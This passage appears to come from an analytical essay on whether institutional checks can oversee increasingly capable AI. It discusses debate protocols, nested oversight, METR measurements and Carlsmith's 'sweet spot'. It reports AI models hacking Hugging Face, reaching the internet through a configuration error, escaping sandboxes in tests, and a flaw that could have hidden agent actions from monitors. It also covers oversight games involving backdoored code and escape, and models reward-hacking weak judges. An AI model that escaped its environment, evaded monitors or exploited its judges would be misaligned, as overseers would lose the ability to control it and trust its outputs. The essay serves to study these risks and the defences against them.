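Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by changing which side has to find a mistake. In their version, a prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then choose an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that part further. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins. In the 600-digit example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 assertions a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. On average, these estimates imply one false assertion,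 which is enough to defeat Alice's claim. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

But Bob could use the same estimates against an honest Alice whose argument needed all 1,000 parts to be true. Each estimate would be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard for her to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not change the conclusion. For example, a safety case based on many overlapping tests might still hold if a few of them turned out to be unreliable. They prove that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument if she can also solve the problems she divides it into. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average even if her argument is unstable, and he needs only about as much computing effort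 as she does. The method therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, which suits a board that can delay a release.

These results depend on assumptions that a superintelligence might violate. (An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.) The judge must answer the small questions at the end correctly, so the method fails if a debater can talk her into a wrong answer. The guarantee is also about average performance over a range of questions, so a system could answer nearly all of them honestly and still deceive the board about the most important one.

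A less obvious difficulty is that Bob needs comparable computing effort. The colour-blind woman can check a prover far more capable than she is, but a debate works only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Overseers could get a critic of equal ability, even if no rival company had one, by having a second copy of the system argue against the first. However, the copies might share the same blind spots or work towards the same outcome. Early experiments with language models have shown some signs that debate helps judges, but they used standard test questions rather than matters in which the debaters had a stake.

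### What an AI-assisted institution would do differently

AI would probably change the work of an audit office the most. McCubbins and Schwartz found that legislators prefer responding to complaints to patrolling for violations, and AI could make patrols much cheaper. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 50 of them corrupt, and its auditors have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of reading at least one of the corrupt decisions. An AI system could read all 100,000 and might find corruption before anybody had suffered enough harm to complain.

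If the auditors' AI wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest decisions, it would give them about 1,000 false alarms and up to 50 real cases. They would have roughly as much to read as before, but the decisions they read would be the ones most likely to be corrupt. The advantage would shrink if the agency used AI too, since it could learn to make corrupt decisions look honest.

A regulator such as the safety board could give a developer's safety case to AI critics from other companies, require the developer's system to answer them, and rule only on the points that remained in dispute, instead of assessing the entire case itself. Members might then have to decide, for example, whether engineers had tested the version they intended to release. Tomašev and colleagues would add certified human overseers with the authority to intervene, and AI judges from independent bodies that undergo strict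 assessments. They also think the overseers would need protection from manipulation and information overload.

A legislative committee could use its own AI system to redo the forecasts behind an agency's budget request, or to search a long bill for unmentioned effects. The committee would then have to consider whether this AI adviser was manipulating it. Drexler suggests a way to remove one reason for manipulation. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the committee adopts it and nothing if it doesn't. If developers reward the adviser for results, it scores 5 on average when the chance of adoption is 50 per cent, and 9 if it can persuade members enough to raise that chance to 90 per cent. If they reward it for how good the plan would be if adopted, it scores 10 in both cases and gains nothing from persuasion. But Drexler admits that users may prefer systems that tell them what they want to hear,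 so competition could still favour manipulative advisers.

Institutions may not be able to avoid using AI. Hadshar expects information to multiply so quickly that journalists and courts won't be able to keep up without AI systems that select what deserves their attention. If those systems come from the companies or officials that journalists and courts are supposed to check, the selection may be biased in ways that are hard to notice. An oversight body could then be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the party it oversees, while still following all its usual procedures.

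### Who checks the checkers

The main objection to this view is that an AI checker also needs checking. If the board can't trust the system it oversees, it has no obvious reason to trust a second system that it doesn't understand either. A third system could check the second, but somebody would then have to check the third. Yudkowsky and Soares raised the same problem about the AI agents that Kraus thought might resist a takeover.

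The board can sometimes verify what an AI critic finds without having to trust the critic. For example, if the critic reports that engineers ran a test on the wrong version of the system, members can check the test records themselves. They learn very little if it says only that the safety case is wrong. A dishonest critic could still waste their time with false alarms or, more seriously, keep quiet about a real flaw. But if the board has several critics, it needs only one that can find the flaw and is willing to report it.

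The board can also choose checkers that are easier to trust than the system they check. A weaker system has fewer ways to deceive people, and people can test it more thoroughly. In nested oversight, people check a modest system, which checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker systems might be able to oversee stronger ones, but say researchers need to learn more about what happens as the stronger systems approach AGI. Measurements so far show oversight becoming less reliable as the capability gap grows.

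Another option is to limit what a checker does and knows. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on Forethought's website, considers how an institution run by AI systems could keep the same goals for a very long time. The institution could give an important decision to a copy of a system restored to its original state, so that later experience could not have changed the copy's goals. Systems that know less about a task could supervise the systems doing it. They might not know whether every action was right, but they could still block a catastrophic one, just as a bank clerk can stop a transfer of the bank's entire reserves without understanding the investment behind it. Systems with different experiences could also vote, which would remove effectively random errors.

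These methods are better at preserving a trustworthy system than at creating one. Restoring a system to its original state helps only if its original goals were acceptable, and voting can't remove a fault that all the voters share. The report focuses on AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. The same methods could also preserve bad goals as easily as good ones, so a captured oversight body might stay captured for a very long time.

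Making a checker weaker or narrower also tends to make it worse at checking. A simple program that looks for forbidden words is easy to trust but easy to evade, while a system that could recognise a superintelligence's most subtle plans might be nearly as hard to trust as the superintelligence. This view requires a checker between these extremes that people can test well enough to trust and that can still catch the violations that matter. Such checkers plausibly exist for systems somewhat more capable than people, but nobody has shown that they exist for a superintelligence.

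Even trustworthy checkers help only if their findings reach people who can act on them. Somebody has to run the ledgers, carry the critics' messages and operate the switches that stop an agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of AI agents itself, could take control of this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Dividing it among several bodies would make this harder, but they think the market would still need some central enforcement. They conclude that those in charge of it must remain "accountable and incorruptible", but leave open how to ensure this.

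## The view that checks matter most before superintelligence

Supporters of the fifth view focus on the intermediate period, when AI systems can do great harm but cannot yet defeat well-built checks. Their view therefore doesn't require a check that could hold a superintelligence. In the intermediate period, checks can prevent disasters, delay the next generation of systems until researchers know how to align them, and keep existing systems under enough control to help with that research.

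Someone who holds this view can accept the pessimists' premise that every limit fails above some capability gap. The safety board would then need to stop dangerous releases only temporarily, perhaps for a few years, while AI systems are hard to supervise but can still be defeated. Its value would depend largely on what others did in that time.

### A window for safe AI labour

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help even more. In the other, people make AI safer using AI systems they can trust or control, which lets them safely use more capable systems for the same work. Carlsmith mainly has alignment research in mind, but he also mentions securing the world's computers, watching for escaped AI systems, and detecting manipulation. He wants the safety loop to outpace the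 capability loop or, failing that, to restrain it.

Suppose ordinary research would take four years to produce systems nobody can control. If AI labour doubles the speed of capability research but does nothing for alignment, those systems arrive after two years, and alignment researchers have done only two years' work. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment researchers have done four years' work by then. Carlsmith thinks that if alignment is fairly hard and gets no comparable help from AI, people are probably headed for disaster unless developers hold back a great deal.

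He calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but people's countermeasures leave them unable to disempower humanity. Better countermeasures make the sweet spot larger. For example, if AI systems helped to secure every important computer network, people could safely use systems that could otherwise break in and escape.

A pause also achieves more inside the sweet spot than before it. If AI makes safety research five times as fast, a three-month pause in capability work allows 15 months' worth of ordinary safety research, instead of the three months' worth it would have allowed before AI could help. This seems to be a reason for companies and governments to save their pauses for later, if they can manage only a limited amount of pausing. But Carlsmith points out that early pauses might make later ones easier, because people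 would have practised cooperating and built some of the infrastructure for it. He also thinks that anyone who races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment deserves scepticism.

Carlsmith calls the stage past the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He expects, though he isn't certain, that people's safety will have to depend partly on a superintelligence's motives. He therefore agrees with the pessimists about much of the final stage. Unlike them, he thinks AI labour used while checks still hold could help to determine those motives.

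Critics doubt that people can use AI labour in this way. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call the plan an "ordering error", because people would need aligned systems before they could safely rely on them for alignment. A commenter on the essay worried that an AI system might produce a theory of artificial minds that made many correct predictions but contained one dangerous mistake. The commenter didn't know whether anybody would be able to spot the mistake.

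Carlsmith takes these worries seriously, including the possibility that AI systems would deliberately sabotage the research. He still thinks people would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour before making a serious attempt to use it. A saboteur inside the sweet spot couldn't seize power, so the danger would come later, if people relied on the faulty research when they built its successor.

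### When temporary checks help and when they hurt

As an invented example, suppose the intermediate period lasts three years, and each year carries a 4 per cent chance of disaster without checks and a 1 per cent chance with them. People then build a superintelligence, which brings a further 20 per cent risk that depends on how well they have aligned it. Without checks, the chance of surviving both stages is 0.96³ × 0.8, or about 71 per cent.

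| Case | Chance of surviving the three years | Later risk | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 88.5% | 20% | 71% |
| Checks, with no effect on alignment | 97.0% | 20% | 78% |
| Checks, with the time gained used for alignment | 97.0% | 15% | 82% |
| Checks that breed complacency | 97.0% | 30% | 68% |

Checks add seven percentage points even if they have no effect on the superintelligence, and eleven or twelve if researchers use the time well. But in the last case people would have been better off without them. A government might see the board approve one system after another, conclude that the problem is under control, and stop funding alignment research. Companies might also cite the checks as a reason to go faster. Carlsmith lists complacency and "cover" for dangerous development among his worries.

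With these numbers, checks do more harm than good if they raise the later risk above about 27 per cent. Someone who thought checks were equally likely to cut this risk to 15 per cent or raise it to 30 per cent would expect a 75 per cent chance of survival. That is better than with no checks, but worse than with checks that have no effect on alignment.

Much of the dispute about temporary checks is therefore about their effect on the later risk. A pessimist who put that risk at 95 per cent would calculate a 4.4 per cent chance of survival without checks and 4.9 per cent with them, only half a percentage point more. If the time gained cut the later risk to 70 per cent, survival would rise to 29 per cent. Such a pessimist should value checks almost entirely for the time they gain.

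The benefit of checks also depends on how long the period lasts. If it lasts one year instead of three, checks raise the chance of survival only from 77 to 79 per cent, and complacency cancels that gain if it pushes the later risk above 22 per cent.

### How long the period may last

Nobody can directly measure how close AI systems are to being able to defeat well-built checks, so researchers track which tasks these systems can complete and how much they speed up AI research.

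*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that typically take people with relevant expertise two hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The analysis predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

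METR later spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this.

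METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

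Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. These answers came from interviews and informal polls, and may be overestimates. But a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take half as long. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the company would work only about 2.2 times as fast as before, until AI could take over some of the remaining work.

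The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the benchmarks are badly misleading. Using internal company data, he calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

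Naam attributes part of the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a computer can score as right or wrong, and real work is rarely that clear-cut. The people who set the benchmark times were also skilled generalist programmers, and a specialist in the field might have finished up to ten times as fast.

His figures don't contradict METR's finding at Anthropic. An AI system that reliably handles 16-minute tasks can greatly speed up a researcher who gives it one after another, even if it would fail at a week-long project. The cause of the acceleration is more disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR was confident only that training compute had not started growing faster.

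If Naam is right about the level of real-world performance but wrong about its growth, the period would not be much longer. Real-world performance would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months at tenfold growth a year, or in a little over three years at threefold growth. The growth rate on real tasks therefore matters more than the present gap, and outsiders have only a few months of data on that rate.

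Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That would not necessarily end the intermediate period, because doing research is different from defeating well-guarded checks, but capabilities would probably grow faster from then on. This evidence is too weak to show that a safety board has only one year, but it does make planning on ten years a large gamble.

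### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two main reasons for the first pause. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company also held back its largest planned training run, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August.

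OpenAI used the time to separate its research computers more strictly and to monitor more of what its models did. If the new monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, or else were expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20 per cent. It also moved safety and alignment work to the secure computers first, while many other tasks involving Astra stayed on hold. This resembles what Carlsmith recommends, though on a very small scale.

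In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. On 23 October, it described the new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

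In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

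These episodes fit an intermediate period fairly well. The models could break into other companies' computers, but people noticed, stopped them and repaired at least some of the weaknesses. In its tests, OpenAI also used AI agents to improve the countermeasures against such agents. The pauses were short, however. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and some work continued throughout the first.

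In each case the company itself decided to pause, largely on evidence from its own systems, and decided when to resume. This is self-restraint rather than an institutional check, because nobody outside these companies ordered the pauses or could have extended them. A company that can end its own pause may do so when pausing hurts its business, even if the danger remains.

Outside bodies did have some power to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Neither organisation could make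 OpenAI wait until they had verified the fixes.

The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will sometimes stop when their own systems alarm them, but much weaker evidence about whether an outside body could stop a company that wanted to continue.

### Speed, warning signs and rivals

The intermediate period may be too short to use, or may not exist. Carlsmith admits that AI systems might be able to disempower humanity by the time they can help much with safety, or might pass through the sweet spot between those two levels of capability too quickly for anyone to benefit. He mainly replies that better countermeasures can widen the sweet spot and that developers can slow down while they are in it. Both depend on preparation, because nobody can build secure computer networks or agree on the terms of a pause in a few weeks. A short period is a reason to build checks earlier, although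 it also reduces what they can achieve.

Overseers might also fail to notice that the period is ending. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by mid-July. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected the acceleration they found. By late October, Anthropic had finished training three more models, none of which the public could test. On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

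As with a treaty against superintelligence, the obvious remedy is to set the threshold well below the point of danger, here with an automatic pause when a system crosses it. The delay of three months or more between the July models and METR's review was harmless if the threshold left enough margin. But companies will press overseers to raise a threshold that leaves a wide one.

More information would help outsiders judge the margin, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a problem for the view because publishing the evidence could shorten the period that overseers are trying to use.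 Letting a regulator read the evidence in confidence would avoid most of this problem.

The last objection is that rivals may not stop. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

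How much it matters if one company refuses checks depends on what the checks are for. Checks can prevent many disasters without covering every company. Suppose that each of four companies contributes one percentage point to the 4 per cent yearly risk in the invented example, and three accept checks that remove three quarters of their share. The yearly risk falls to 1.75 per cent, and the overall chance of survival rises from 71 to 76 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if all four accepted.

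They are much less able to delay superintelligence. If the fourth company keeps going and builds a superintelligence on schedule, the other three gain only the alignment research they can finish while waiting and persuade the fourth to use. A company with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety and still finish first. Without such a lead, delay requires someone who can stop the fourth company, and the other three can't do that by restraining themselves.

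## How fast oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

How long people can rely on checks depends on how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. If a small lead is enough to defeat an overseer, AI checkers can't constrain systems stronger than themselves, and checks will work only briefly. If oversight weakens slowly, checks will work for longer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) made a first attempt to measure this rate by having language models play games against each other.

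### Four games of oversight

Each game has an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the two debaters are its opponents. In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds hidden malicious behaviour to a program, and the Guard inspects the result. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates this role-play and decides the outcome.

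The researchers used the results to give each model two ratings in each game, one as guard and one as opponent. These work like chess ratings. If *G* is the guard's rating and *H* is the opponent's, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A guard should win 50 per cent of games against an opponent with the same rating, and 9.1 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these task ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured roughly by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They expected task skill to go through three phases as general ability increases. At first it doesn't improve, just as a slightly brighter toddler still can't play chess. Above some minimum, it rises in a straight line with general ability. It levels off when there is nothing left to learn, as in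 noughts and crosses, where two superintelligent players would always draw. Models roughly followed this curve in a simple counting game, where their ratings levelled off once they had found the perfect strategy.

The third phase could be very useful to overseers, because a superintelligence gains nothing from its extra ability in a task that people can already do perfectly. The colour-blind woman's coin toss is a check of this kind, since intelligence doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin toss. But Engels and colleagues didn't assume this levelling off when they extrapolated their results from the four oversight games to larger capability gaps. The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the guard in general ability.

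| Game | Guard's estimated success | Who gains more task skill from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

### Why the slopes matter more than the scores

At this gap, the judge in Debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time, which is by far the highest rate of the four games but hardly better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A guard that played at random would almost never win the other three games, so the 13.5 per cent success rate in Mafia may reflect more real oversight than the higher rate in Debate.

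The scores also depend on rules the researchers chose, such as the number of villagers. The slopes, meaning how much task skill each side gains from greater general ability, are a better guide to the future. Suppose a guard starts with a task rating 300 points above its opponent's, which gives it an 85 per cent chance of winning. Every 100 points of general ability add 100 points to the guard's rating but 200 to the opponent's. Once both have gained 300 points of general ability, they are evenly matched. After 700, the guard is 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. If the slopes were reversed, a guard that started well behind would catch up and then pull ahead.

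The slopes favoured the guard in three of the four games. In Debate, stronger opponents did no better than weak ones, presumably because greater skill helps the debater defending the truth as much as the one defending the falsehood. Backdoor Code is more worrying because opponents gained so much from general ability that the estimate for a 400-point gap is only 10 per cent, even though the strongest of them won hardly more than half their games against the weakest guards. A favourable slope helps only overseers who keep improving their guards, so a safety board that used the same AI checker for five years would get no benefit.

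All four scores are extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, because the strongest of the 14 models was only 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, with models much weaker than today's. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to, and a model that can describe an escape in a role-play might not be able to carry one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents more often produced malicious programs that worked, but they were no better at hiding them, so the steep slope is weak evidence about deception. The debaters were also certain to oppose each other, whereas more capable systems might not be. The study is reasonable evidence that some kinds of oversight weaken faster than others, but very weak evidence that any real overseer would fail nine times out of ten.

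### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight splits the capability gap into steps, with each system overseeing the next. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of task skill on both sides, and the last system is 400 points above the first guard. If guards have no head start, meaning no lead over an opponent of equal general ability, a single step succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time. If overseers split the gap into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and both succeed 5.8 per cent of the time. With a 400-point head start, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Each of two steps then succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time.

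| Number of steps | No head start | 400-point head start | 800-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% | 93% |

A longer chain adds at most eight percentage points here, and it does harm when the guard has no head start. A head start of 400 rating points adds 41 percentage points even with a single step. In this example, designing a check that favours the overseer helps much more than adding overseers. The safety board might get such an advantage from a rule that nobody may release a system without the board's approval, or from tests that the developer hasn't seen. Nobody knows how many rating points these measures would be worth.

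Chains become valuable when the gap and the head start are both large. With a gap of 2,000 points and a head start of 1,500, a single step would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, and a chain of five steps 99 per cent of the time. With the same gap and no head start, a single step would almost certainly fail, and adding steps would lower the chance of success further.

The scores for the four games already assume the best number of steps for each game, so overseers couldn't improve them by lengthening the chain. The models played only single steps. The results for chains are calculations that assume the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be. If a guard misses a fault and passes it on to the next, a long chain could be less reliable than calculated.

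Overseers would also have to succeed again and again, as developers kept building new systems. Suppose each period of length *τ* brings a probability *p* of losing control permanently. The chance of still having control after time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*), and it falls to one half after

*τ* × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*).

If the risk is 10 per cent a year, this half-life is about 6.6 years. At 1 per cent a year, it is 69 years. A 10 per cent risk every month would shorten it to 6.6 months, so people could gain time by taking the risk less often as well as by reducing it. The formula assumes a constant risk, which is optimistic if the capability gap keeps growing. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, the chance of having lost control after three years would be about 50 per cent.

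### Head starts in chess

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of its pieces, so the results show how far a better position can make up for less skill. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is far stronger than any human, and its developers run versions specialised for odds games. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games, played for prize money, in which the engine started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would score evenly against it at these odds. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2,600 should then score about 76 per cent, although they would have almost no chance from an equal position.

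The engine did much better in faster games. With three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move, it started without a rook against some of the world's top 50 players and still won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman calculates that it performed about 600 rating points better in these games than in the slow ones. It moved quickly in both, so the difference came mainly from how long the humans had to think. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also lost two fast matches, 14–2 when the engine started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

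A given head start also becomes less useful as the engine improves. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an earlier Leela Chess Zero post, introduced a version that gives up its queen in return for a knight, as a challenge for lower-rated players. By March 2026, this version was beating most of the masters and grandmasters who tried it in fast games. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, managed it, with a total score of 20–14.

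These results undermine the earlier calculation that an engine without its queen would play at a rating of about 1,500. In fast games, people need a rating of roughly 2,400, close to international master strength, to break even at those odds. In the slow games, even with the head start, every player who beat the engine had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as judged by another chess program, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

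Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence, since chess rewards speed far more than most real tasks do. Extra time does help people in odds chess, which partly supports them, but most players still couldn't hold their own with an extra rook and 90 minutes a game. Chess also differs from oversight in a less reassuring way, because an engine can't persuade anyone to return its missing rook, whereas an AI system might be able to regain access or resources that its overseers had withheld.

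### Weak judges and strong debaters

Other researchers have tested debate more thoroughly, often by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, at least when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

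Two studies from 2024 suggested that this advantage might be limited. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when nothing was hidden. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument. They add that consultancy looks worse than it is when the adviser is forced to defend answers it would reject.

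Their own experiment removed both advantages. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and it rose mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong ones.

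The critic could help even when it was far more capable than the judge. In one successful pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. With only five pairings, this is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule. If it holds, a larger capability gap doesn't always weaken oversight, because the judge can also benefit from a more capable critic. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument added nothing, so a board might get most of the benefit from one good critique.

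These judges faced models that hadn't been trained on their verdicts. An AI system trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge gave higher and higher marks while its verdicts became less reliable, but adding a critic kept them reliable for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it with the correct answers.

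When the researchers weakened the judge, its reliability fell faster. Letting the model reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge, which supports the idea that better procedure can sometimes make up for a weaker overseer. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it soon won almost every debate. They think models will learn to exploit the judge unless rules restrict the players, and they admit that a strict word limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

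The gap in this experiment was also narrow, since the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself. Every problem had a definite answer. Whether a system is safe to release is much less definite, and a judge might find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the model to give wrong answers, and found that training led it to ignore the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned a different goal might not lose it so easily. The same doubt applies to the opponents in the four games, which were also following instructions.

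People may be better judges of debates than weak AI systems are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on questions about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. People chose the correct one of two answers 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. A single adviser didn't help them. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the other AI judges showed no clear change. This is a problem for nested oversight, which depends on weaker AI systems being able to judge stronger ones.

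Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several people's judgments. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when they counted votes cast after the debate and weighted them by confidence. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further, and panels of identical AI judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. The safety board might therefore do better to vote separately after hearing a debate than to talk until everybody agrees. Even the best method in this experiment, however, got about a third of the answers wrong.

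## Whether institutions can act in time

In odds chess, people did much worse against the engine when they had to hurry. Overseers are at a similar disadvantage if an AI system can do serious harm in minutes and they need weeks to respond. They have to notice that something is wrong, attribute it to a source, decide what to do, and act. If the harm continues until they finish, the amount of harm depends on the total time, so speeding up one stage achieves little when another takes much longer.

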